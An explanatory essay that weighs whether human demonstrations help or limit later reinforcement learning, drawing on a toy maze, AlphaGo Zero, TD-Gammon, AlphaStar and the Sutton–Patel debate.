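# Whether human demonstration data helps or caps reinforcement learning that builds on it

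## Demonstrations, trial and error, and what a cap would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Imitation learning trains a system to predict a person's next action, using demonstrations, which are records of what people did in given situations. Engineers often use imitation first and RL afterwards, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that instead began from random play and beat a predecessor that had started from human games. Researchers still disagree about whether human data helps RL or limits it, partly over facts and partly because they use "helps"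 and "limits" in several senses.

### Basic terms

In a hypothetical maze, two routes lead from the entrance to the exit, one of 60 steps and one of 40. They split at the first junction. Each route passes six junctions, every junction has three openings, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. The learner receives a reward only if it reaches the exit. The reward is 1 minus 0.01 for each step taken, so the long route earns 0.4 and the short one 0.6. A reward that arrives only after a long run of correct choices is called sparse.

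The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Usually it is a neural network that gives each action a in situation s a probability, π(a|s). RL searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. An untrained policy picks openings at random, so it completes any given route on average once in 3^6 = 729 attempts. After a success, RL raises the probability of the turns that led to it. Trying actions of unknown value is called exploration, and it takes far more attempts as the task gets longer. If each route had twenty junctions, a random policy would complete a given route about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

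Now suppose a person who knows only the long route walks it a few times. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the policy to minimise the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded situations and actions, which gives the person's choices high probability. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. If the clone picks the person's opening 99% of the time, it completes the long route in 0.99^6, or about 94%, of attempts. But the record covers only situations the person met, so a clone that strays has no example of what to do next, and one mistake leads to others. Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blindfolded Controller* that the theoretical bound on the performance lost to these errors grows with the square of the task's length.

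A learner has a human start if RL begins from such a clone, and learns from scratch if RL begins from random weights with no demonstrations. In games with an opponent, either kind of learner can train against copies of itself, which is called self-play, so that its opponents improve as it does.

One more term matters for what follows. A KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure) is a cost that the learner pays during RL for moving away from a reference policy, here the human clone. The learner then maximises

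reward − β × Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_human(a|s)]

where the sum runs over the available actions and β sets the strength of the pull. The sum is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the learner favours an action that the clone almost never takes.

### How demonstrations enter reinforcement learning

The most familiar way to use demonstrations is to train a model to imitate a person, then start RL from the resulting weights. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) gives the original AlphaGo as an example and describes several other uses, which have quite different requirements for the human data.

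Many RL algorithms store past experience and retrain on samples of it, so engineers can easily add human demonstrations to the stored data and keep them there throughout training. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations works this way. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (2021) includes a version of this method for a maze, in which demonstrations made up half of every training batch. The demonstrations carried no rewards, so the experimenters assigned a reward of 100 to the last step of each and zero to the rest.

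Keeping the demonstrations can protect a skill that RL would otherwise erode. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026), a robot policy succeeded on 33.1% of a set of hard grasps before RL. RL alone raised its success on ordinary test objects by about 20 points but lowered it on the hard grasps by about 10. RL with demonstrations made the same gain without the loss, but it did not improve success on the hard grasps, where the difference from the starting policy was 0.5 points (95% interval −8.9 to +9.9).

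Another option is a continuing penalty on the policy's distance from the demonstrator, measured by KL divergence or in some other way. Mu and Su describe a method called DAPG that adds an imitation term to each RL update and shrinks its weight as training proceeds. This assumes that the demonstrator's actions are at least as good as the policy's early on, but that once the policy has caught up, the imitation term would only bias it.

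In a simulator, demonstrations can also supply starting positions. If the maze learner starts at the last junction on the person's route, a random choice succeeds one time in three. Once it has learned that turn, it starts one junction earlier, and so on back to the entrance. The learner uses the places the person reached without copying any of the person's actions. A search that would have taken hundreds of attempts becomes six short searches, one for each junction.

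Finally, demonstrations can be the source of the reward itself. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this with an expert's routes through a city, and warns that many reward functions fit the same routes. The method is attractive when nobody can write the goal down. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), this is common in the control of particle accelerators, where operators judge a "good" beam by intuition built up over decades. The method also makes an expert's blind spots more serious, because they become part of the definition of success.

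### What "helps" and "caps" can mean

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list ways to measure the benefit of earlier training, including the "jumpstart" (the score before any learning on the new task), the time needed to reach a chosen score, and the final score. Training that starts from human demonstrations may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the claim that demonstrations help could refer to any of them.

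- The learner improves faster. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), runs that first imitated an expert converged sooner than runs that did not, on the same budget of a million steps. (The experts were trained RL agents, not people.)
- The learner reaches reward that it would otherwise never have found. In two of the same paper's tasks, the runs without pretraining never reached the target score within the budget. "Never" depends on that budget, since even the twenty-junction maze yields to enough billions of attempts.
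- The learner ends higher. This is the hardest benefit to establish because, as Taylor and Stone note, it is often difficult to tell whether a learner has stopped improving.

Here, a cap is a limit on final performance that a learner starting from human demonstrations would not have met if it had learned from scratch. People use the word for three different things. One is that imitation alone stops near the demonstrator's level. Mu and Su say that a pure imitator cannot outperform the person it copies, and the clone in the maze will never average more than 0.4. This limit applies to systems that do no RL, and it does not show what happens once RL begins.

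A penalty that is never removed also holds the policy back. Suppose the clone takes the opening to the short route 0.5% of the time. With β at 0.05, switching completely to that opening would add a penalty of about 0.26 at the first junction alone, more than the 0.2 gained from the short route.

The third is that the starting point still matters after the penalty is gone. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the starting point has a lasting effect. It compared agents trained only to imitate expert behaviour with agents that had also tried alternatives to the expert's actions and learned from what followed. After RL, the second group performed substantially better. Both groups had expert data, however, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether having none would have been better still.

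Human demonstrations can both help and cap the same system. In the six-junction maze, the learner with a human start earns about 0.38 per attempt at first, and RL soon raises that to a reliable 0.4. But it completes the short route only about once in 48,600 attempts, because it takes the right first opening in 0.5% of attempts and then has to guess at five junctions the person never saw. Each further success on the long route makes this rarer. The learner from scratch earns almost nothing at first, but it is as likely to find the short route as the long one. If every learner settles on the first route that works, half the runs from scratch end on the short route at 0.6 and half on the long route at 0.4. Their average is 0.5, so the learning curve from scratch starts below the curve with a human start and ends above it.

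The result depends on the maze. With twenty junctions, the starting policy trained on human demonstrations still completes the long route in about 82% of attempts, while the success rate of the learner from scratch stays at zero for any practical training budget. The result also depends on the learner, since one that kept exploring for long enough would find the short route from either start.

Learning curves also cross in real experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) used flawed advice from a language model in two ways. A network trained to reproduce the advised actions started with high scores, fell almost to zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps as new experience overwrote what it had copied, and then recovered. A second network was initialized differently, with no initial preference among actions. It began near zero and reached about 0.9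 within 0.5 million steps in most of the variants with one flawed skill. Both networks had the advice, so the first network's early lead and later collapse came from how the demonstrations were used.

### The two-starts test

To settle directly whether human demonstrations help or cap RL, an experiment must train the same learner twice, with the same RL algorithm and budget, once starting from demonstrations and once from scratch. Comparing a pure imitator with a pure RL system shows only that imitation without RL is weaker, and comparing two finished systems doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from the effects of other design differences. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) listed as an open question how a chess network would behave if it trained on human games first and then with RL.

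A test will also favour the learner that started from human data if it stops before the learning curves cross. Taylor and Stone add that experimenters must decide whether to count the resources used in the learner's earlier training or ignore them, and with human data those resources include people's time.

Khan and colleagues ran a test of this form, with a pretrained model in place of the human demonstrator. The model read a description of each situation and picked an action. The runs within each task shared a network, settings and number of steps, and differed only in the policy's starting weights. These are average scores on test episodes for five of the seven tasks (higher is better):

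| Task | Training steps | Demonstrator alone | RL from scratch | RL from a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1 million | 209.0 | 185.3 | 263.5 |
| Highway driving | 500,000 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| MultiRoom, smaller | 2 million | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.679 |
| MultiRoom, larger | 2 million | 0.604 | 0.000 | 0.471 |
| Skiing | 5 million | −3,677 | −3,899 | −3,348 |

In Lunar Lander and Skiing, RL that started from the clone finished higher than both the demonstrator and RL from scratch. In the highway task, which RL learns quickly unaided, cloning made little difference. MultiRoom, a chain of connected rooms, is the task most like the maze. RL from scratch never reached the goal there, while the cloned learner did, but further RL didn't lift it above the model it had copied. Because RL from scratch scored zero, the comparison gives no reason to think the cloned start caused this apparent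 cap. Khan and colleagues also chose most of their tasks because RL alone struggles with them, so a learner from scratch was unlikely to do better than a cloned one.

Tests on language models can't include a starting point free of human data, because even the "base" model has already learned to predict a great deal of human text. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran the same RL for 300 steps on one small model from several starting points. The version that had first imitated a stronger model's solutions earned more reward in training than the base model did, but scored no better on held-out tasks. The paper hypothesizes that imitation instilled habits specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplified.

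For two-player games the usual measure of final performance is the Elo rating, which converts a gap in rating points into a probability of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player is expected to win 50% of games against an opponent with the same rating, and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, whose training started from human games, at 4,858. This 327-point gap predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87% of games, and it won 89 in a 100-game match. Ratings are relative to the pool of players, so ratings from different pools can't be compared.

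### Research judgment

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to tell which problems, ideas and experiments will prove worthwhile. It is a policy in the sense used above, where the situation is what a field knows at some moment and the action is the choice of what to try next. Demonstrations are plentiful, since every project a scientist took up and every proposal a panel funded records a choice. An outcome reward, which is measured from what happens after the action, is much harder to get. An experiment may take months, and the worth of an idea may become clear only when other people build on it. An expert can give an opinion of the idea before any of this happens.

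Late and sparse outcomes resemble the twenty-junction maze, where a learner without demonstrations makes no progress. Researchers' past choices could serve as demonstrations, but they cover only the ideas that researchers thought worth trying, so a system that learned from them might seldom test one that the field had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues observe that most language agents already learn from expert data because many environments lack a reward that can be checked. Experts' opinions could replace the missing reward, much as the accelerator operators' intuition does, but RL would then train the system to choose what experts approve of, which may differ from what turns out to be worthwhile.

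## The case that human data limits the learner: AlphaGo Zero and learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that an AI system ends up stronger if it learns from the consequences of its own actions, and that human data eventually holds it back. Sutton invented many of the main methods of RL and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver led RL research at DeepMind, including the work on AlphaGo Zero, the best-known evidence for their position. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games. It is much less clear whether human games had held its predecessors back, because DeepMind also changed several other parts of the program.

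### Sutton's argument from history

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that a pattern recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their systems, and this helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further improvement. Eventually a rival approach wins by putting far more computation into search and learning. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so Sutton expects any method that can't use more of it to lose in the end.

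In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In Go, about twenty years after the chess result, massive search again beat approaches built on human knowledge, and learning by self-play was also important.

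Most of these examples concern rules and features that people wrote by hand. Demonstrations are different, because a general learning method can learn from them and then keep learning. Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". His reasons are mostly about researchers, who have limited time and become attached to an approach. He adds that human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale. That is a fair criticism of hand-written rules, but starting a neural network from human games changes only its initial weights and doesn't make it more complicated.

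In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why a system couldn't start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton granted that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but said that in practice it always had been. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. This is a generalisation about past research programmes. It might make a laboratory wary of investing heavily in human data, but it doesn't imply that a particular network will finish weaker because it began with demonstrations. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one period of history and need not hold for the next seventy years.

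Sutton objects that a language model learns to imitate what people said but has no goal, so nothing in its training marks one answer as right and another as wrong. Patel had suggested that imitation supplies a prior, a reasonable first guess that experience can improve. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and that imitation alone contains no such truth. In RL, he said, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can check the knowledge people give it about what to do. By that reasoning, a Go network trained on human games has a legitimate prior, since wins and losses will correct it.

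Part of the disagreement is about aims. Sutton wants agents that can discover things as people do, and he thinks that building in our discoveries makes the process of discovery harder to see. Silver takes the same view. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a talk in which Silver said that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Someone with that aim has a reason to start from scratch even when starting from human data would produce a stronger system.

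### Imitating people and being judged by them

Silver and Sutton make two claims in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, one about human actions as training examples and one about human opinion as a reward. The claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for a learner that starts from human data.

Silver and Sutton claim that copying people "in isolation" has not produced superhuman ability across many important subjects and probably can't. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside the existing data, so a system can't find them by copying it. A system that copies people may also inherit their mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago, which might explain them in Newton's terms. People moved beyond both views by forming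 hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system would have to do the same.

The phrase "in isolation" limits the claim to systems that only imitate, which leaves room for imitation followed by RL. One of the paper's leading examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

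The claim about reward applies to systems that do use RL. Silver and Sutton use the term prejudgement for cases such as an expert scoring a proposed experiment before anyone runs it. If the expert underrates the proposal, RL steers the system away from it. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Their remedy is a grounded reward, which measures what happened after the action, as an outcome reward does. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good, rather than scoring the recipe in advance.

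In the six-junction maze of the previous section, a learner could start from random weights and still end up on the long route if its reward came from a judge who believed the long route was the only good one. A learner that had copied the long route could still discover the short one if it explored enough and its reward came from reaching the exit. So the limit set by a human judge comes from the reward, whether or not the learner starts from human demonstrations.

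Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol shows why the distinction matters. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls that expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's win. Kahn points out that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs-down during training, which illustrates the claim about reward. But the AlphaGo that played move 37 had started by imitating human games. Because its reward came from winning, it could still learn to play a move that human experts considered a mistake.

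In science, getting a grounded reward can take time and money because it can require experiments on physical systems. At a panel that Harris covered, the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said RL can be expected to work well where a system can run many experiments quickly and almost for free, as in Go. Silver agreed that RL isn't always the right solution and recommended it for areas where a system can learn from small mistakes.

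Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose aim goes further than anything in his paper with Sutton. He has said that it will build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Huang and Lin, whose venture capital firm Sequoia has invested in the company, describe the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as having no pre-training and no imitation. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also an investor. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which began by imitating human players.

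The size of the investment shows how much the backers expect from the approach, but the evidence that a system can learn without any human examples comes mainly from games.

### Backgammon: Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

The backgammon results came more than twenty years before AlphaGo Zero. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares two programs that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. One taught itself, and the other, Neurogammon, learned from a database of expert games. Neurogammon's input described the position of every piece and included handcrafted features, quantities computed from the board to capture concepts experts use. The program played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

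TD-Gammon began with random weights and played both sides of every game. Its network estimated the likely outcome of each position it could move to, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. It learned by a method of Sutton's called temporal difference (TD) learning:

change in weights = α × (next estimate − current estimate) × Σ λ^(t−k) × gradient of estimate k

Here α sets the size of each step, t is the current move, and the sum runs over the moves so far. The gradient gives the direction to change the weights to raise an estimate. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning before a move and 70% after it, the update raises the earlier estimate slightly. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so over many games information about winning spreads back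 towards the opening.

TD-Gammon's first networks took only the raw board as input. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best one played about as well as Neurogammon, which was trained on expert games and used handcrafted features. When Tesauro gave the self-taught program the same features, it far surpassed Neurogammon and every other backgammon program of the time. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

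TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years nearly all experts had played three of the opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed spot, hoping to build a strong position there. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried this and won tournaments with it, and the old move almost disappeared.

TD-Gammon's results strongly support learning from outcomes rather than from expert moves. They are weaker evidence for discarding human knowledge, because the program's best version relied on features that Tesauro had designed from expert concepts.

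Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, had already run a tighter comparison. He gave identical networks the same description of the board, then trained one by self-play and the other on his own choice of the best move in each position. For the end of the game, when both players are only removing pieces, he used about 1,700 expert examples, and the self-taught network caught up as he made the networks larger. For races, where the two sides can no longer block or hit each other, he used about 3,100 examples, and the self-taught network came close. That test measured agreement with Tesauro's own choices, so it favoured the network trained on them. On the full game, the self-taught network beat comparable networks trained on a very large set of expert data.

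None of these experiments trained a network on expert games and then let it continue by self-play. In 1995 Tesauro's list of ideas still to try included training on recorded expert games and alternating short lessons from experts with longer periods of self-play.

### How AlphaGo Zero trains

The first AlphaGo programs combined two networks with a tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. The policy network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by RL, while the value network learned to predict the winner. The search judged positions using both the value network and rollouts, in which a simple, fast policy played the game out to the end.

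AlphaGo Zero uses a single network and no rollouts. The network receives the positions of the stones over the last eight moves and whose turn it is. It returns a probability π_net(a) for each move a, which can be any of the 361 points on the board or a pass. It also returns a value v between −1 and +1, which predicts whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (+1). The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

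Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not yet examined:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × π_net(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move a, and c controls exploration. The network evaluates the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there.

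Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, so its score is about 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.05 and no visits, so its average value is set to zero and its score is 0.5. The search tries B next. If the positions after B turn out well, the search keeps visiting it, even though the network gave it a low probability.

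After 1,600 simulations, the share of visits that each move received becomes a second set of probabilities, π_search(a). These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. The program plays a full game against itself, choosing every move from the search probabilities. For the first 30 moves it chooses in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it takes the most visited move. The winner's positions receive a result z of +1 and the loser's −1.

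Training then adjusts the network on positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π_search(a) log π_net(a) + k × (sum of squared weights)

The first part makes the network better at predicting who wins. The second makes its move probabilities resemble those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. If the search gave 1,000 of its 1,600 visits to a move that the network had rated at 5%, training pulls the network's probability for that move towards 62.5%. A new version of the network takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. The stronger network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets for training the next version.

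The second part of this formula is almost the same as the loss used in behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which improves as the network does, whereas a fixed collection of human games does not improve.

### The results in Go

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, and used a network with 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that lets information pass around them. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

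The second run doubled the number of blocks and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. This larger program is the one that beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues describe the three programs as follows:

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training began from | human moves | human moves | random play |
| Handcrafted features and rollouts | yes | yes | no |
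| Network | separate policy and value networks, 12 convolutional layers each | one residual network, size not stated | one residual network, 40 blocks |
| Training time | several months | not stated | 40 days |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

During the first run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go, including corner sequences that professionals play, though it later came to prefer new variations on some of them. It sometimes learned things in a different order than people do. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

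DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves in games from the KGS server, mostly played by amateurs. It predicted the human move in 60.4% of test positions, a record at the time. On a separate set of professional games, it matched 54.3% of moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the first run. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within its first 24 hours of training. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the imitation network levelled off near 3,500 Elo after about 40 hours, about 500 points below the self-taught one.

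The self-taught network was worse than the human-trained one at guessing which move a professional would play, but better at predicting who would win the professional's game, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Training a network to win doesn't reward it for reproducing human mistakes. But AlphaGo Zero's choices didn't become steadily less human as it got stronger. The stronger network from the second run matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the network from the first.

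The imitation network's rating is also surprisingly high. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated at 3,144. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from games with different thinking times, but it suggests that a network trained largely on amateur games could play above professional level once it had a good tree search. Pure imitation limits the moves the network chooses on its own, but that limit need not apply to a program that uses the network to guide a search.

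### What the comparisons leave open

Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge. Silver and colleagues found in their own measurements that a good share of the improvement came from the network's design.

DeepMind trained four networks on the same collection of AlphaGo Zero's games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's convolutional layers with residual ones added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. The total gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, so adding these gains would leave roughly 250 for everything else, including the 40-block network, the new training loop and the absence of a human start. This estimate is only approximate because all four networks learned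 from games that a strong player had already produced, and a better design might add more or less when the network has to produce its own.

AlphaGo Master is a much closer comparison. It used the same kind of network, RL algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, and its rating was only 327 Elo points lower. But Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts, so its initial training on human games was only one of at least three differences between the programs.

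Silver and colleagues don't give the size of Master's network or the length of its training, and either could matter a great deal. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, AlphaGo Zero's first run ended near 4,000 Elo and its second at 5,185. That difference is more than three times the 327 points between Zero and Master, though some of it comes from longer thinking time in the final tournament. If Master had a smaller network or trained for less time, that alone might explain the 327 points.

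The other differences could also have worked in Master's favour. Handcrafted features made TD-Gammon much stronger, and if they helped Master too, starting from human games may have lowered its rating by more than 327 points. The published results are consistent with human games handicapping Master a lot, a little, or not at all.

Starting from human games could plausibly do harm under this algorithm. If human players almost never choose a certain move, a network trained on their games might give it a probability of 0.0001. With c at 1, the exploration part of the move's score is still only 0.004 after 1,600 visits. Unless the alternatives look bad, the search will ignore the move and training will not raise its probability. AlphaGo Zero guards against this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that any move may be tried. Master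 trained with the same algorithm, so the noise should also have countered the biases it learned from human games.

The experiment with the imitation network can't settle whether human data helps or limits later RL, because that network did no RL. Silver and colleagues conclude that pure RL takes only a few more hours than training on human data and ends up much stronger, which is true of the comparison they ran. To test how human games affect a learner that goes on to self-play, they would have had to start AlphaGo Zero's training loop from the imitation network's weights and run it for the same three days. They had both the weights and the training loop, but they report no such run.

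Master, which started from human data, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. That start therefore did not cap it at human strength, though it may have left Master weaker than training from scratch would have.

### Open Go programs

Several other groups have rebuilt AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero and published the code, so they could have run the missing experiment. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Facebook's ELF OpenGo, the volunteer project Leela Zero and Tencent's PhoenixGo. *Minigo* describes a version that trained from scratch for ten days on 800 TPUs and then played evenly with Leela Zero. None of these projects appears to have published two matched self-play runs, one starting from human games and the other from random weights.

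Their results do show how much two self-taught programs can differ. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which used computation about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. If changes to the training method can matter that much between two self-play programs, the 327-point gap between Zero and Master is weak evidence for any single cause. Leela Zero also trained at various points on games generated with ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, so its training wasn't pure self-play. These demonstrations from another program probably made it learn faster, but nobody trained a second Leela Zero without them for comparison.

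The nearest thing to a comparison of human and self-play data in Go is in a hobbyist's project notes, indexed by Ecosyste.ms. The hobbyist had trained networks on both and had the impression that self-play games were better for learning openings and human games for learning endings. This impression did not come from a controlled test.

A proper test is now possible. In July 2024 KataGo added to its *Extra Networks* page a network trained on many human games by players of all ranks, separate from the project's main training run. Someone could train that network further by self-play and train a second network of the same design from random weights, using the same number of self-play games for each.

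## The case that human data is needed: AlphaStar and deep Q-learning from demonstrations

RL makes the actions that led to reward more likely, so it cannot improve a learner that never earns any. A learner that first imitates people will succeed some of the time, and trial and error can then improve on those successes. The usual evidence is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. DeepMind trained versions of it with and without human games, and the version without them played worse than the easiest opponent built into the game. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which DeepMind tested on 42 Atari games, learned much faster than a learner without human data, but that learner eventually scored higher in about half of the games.

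### Why early success matters

Suppose a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the current policy succeeds with probability p. A basic RL algorithm called policy gradient then changes the weights, on average, in proportion to

p × (average gradient of Σ log π(a|s) over the successful attempts)

where the sum runs over the actions in one attempt. If p is close to zero, so is the update. In the twenty-junction maze, p was almost zero for a random policy but high for the human clone, so only the clone would learn anything in practice.

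Patel made this argument to Sutton in their interview, saying that a model trained on human text gets answers right some of the time, which gives learning from experience something to build on. After Sutton rejected the idea, Patel replied at greater length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he described imitation learning as RL with a very short horizon. Each attempt is one token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the model earns more reward the better it predicts the token the person wrote.

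The mathematics supports the comparison. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the person's token. If an RL algorithm gave a reward of 1 for producing that token and 0 for any other, the average update would be q × (gradient of log q). The update in imitation learning is the gradient of log q. Both push the weights in the same direction, but the RL learner must produce the right token before it gets any reward. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the imitation update is 1,000 times larger than the average RL update. A demonstration also teaches something at every step, whereas Patel estimates that a language model learns about one bit from the outcome of an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

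Patel grants that matching a person is not the same as being right, but his main concern is whether imitation helps a model learn afterwards from tasks with real answers. His evidence is that RL on top of pretrained language models has produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and working software, and that nobody knew how to achieve these results with RL from scratch. This is good evidence that human text gives a large head start, but weaker evidence that nothing else could, because nobody has put a comparable effort into a model without human text.

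Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, because the supply is limited but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He accepts that AlphaZero was better than AlphaGo, though it also used much more computation. He infers that human data stops helping much with enough scale, not that it does harm. He thinks a method that starts from nothing will probably outperform the others one day, and he disagrees with Sutton mostly about how to get there.

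The argument also applies much more to some tasks than to others. A game of Go between two equally weak players still has a winner, so self-play from random weights produces informative results from the first game. In StarCraft II, a player loses only when all of its buildings are destroyed, which may never happen when both players act at random.

The standard cases for and against human data come from overlapping teams. Two years after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver led the AlphaStar team with Oriol Vinyals, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

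### How AlphaStar uses human games

In StarCraft II each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and sees only what their own units can see. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go, and takes thousands of actions before the game ends. It also doesn't use the tree search that improved AlphaGo Zero's moves during training. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research problem, found that standard RL agents could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

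DeepMind used human games in four ways. Vinyals and colleagues began with 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in the top 22%. They trained one network per race to predict the players' actions, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Before any RL, the resulting networks ranked above 84% of human players on average, and their weights were the starting point for all later training.

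Second, DeepMind used the imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty, which it applied to every agent throughout RL.

DeepMind also rewarded agents for following human strategies. The team summarized the player's strategy in each replay as the first 20 units and buildings in order, plus a list of everything the player built or researched during the game. In RL, a main agent often received one of these summaries at random and earned extra reward for playing similarly. The build-order reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a worker, a barracks and a factory, and the agent built a worker, a refinery and a factory, the two orders are one substitution apart. Each extra reward was active only 25% of the time. Agents also trained without a summary, which let them choose their own strategy, and they played without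 one in the final tests.

The last use was to restart some agents from the human imitator. AlphaStar trained in a league of opponents because two copies that only play each other can keep learning to beat the other's latest strategy while forgetting how to beat older ones. Main agents trained to beat everyone in the league, while exploiters trained to find weaknesses in either the main agents or the league as a whole. Once an exploiter had found a weakness or run out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league as a future opponent. Exploiters that targeted the main agents then always went back to the imitator's weights, and the others had a 25% chance of doing so. Each restarted exploiter could look for a new weakness without relearning the game.

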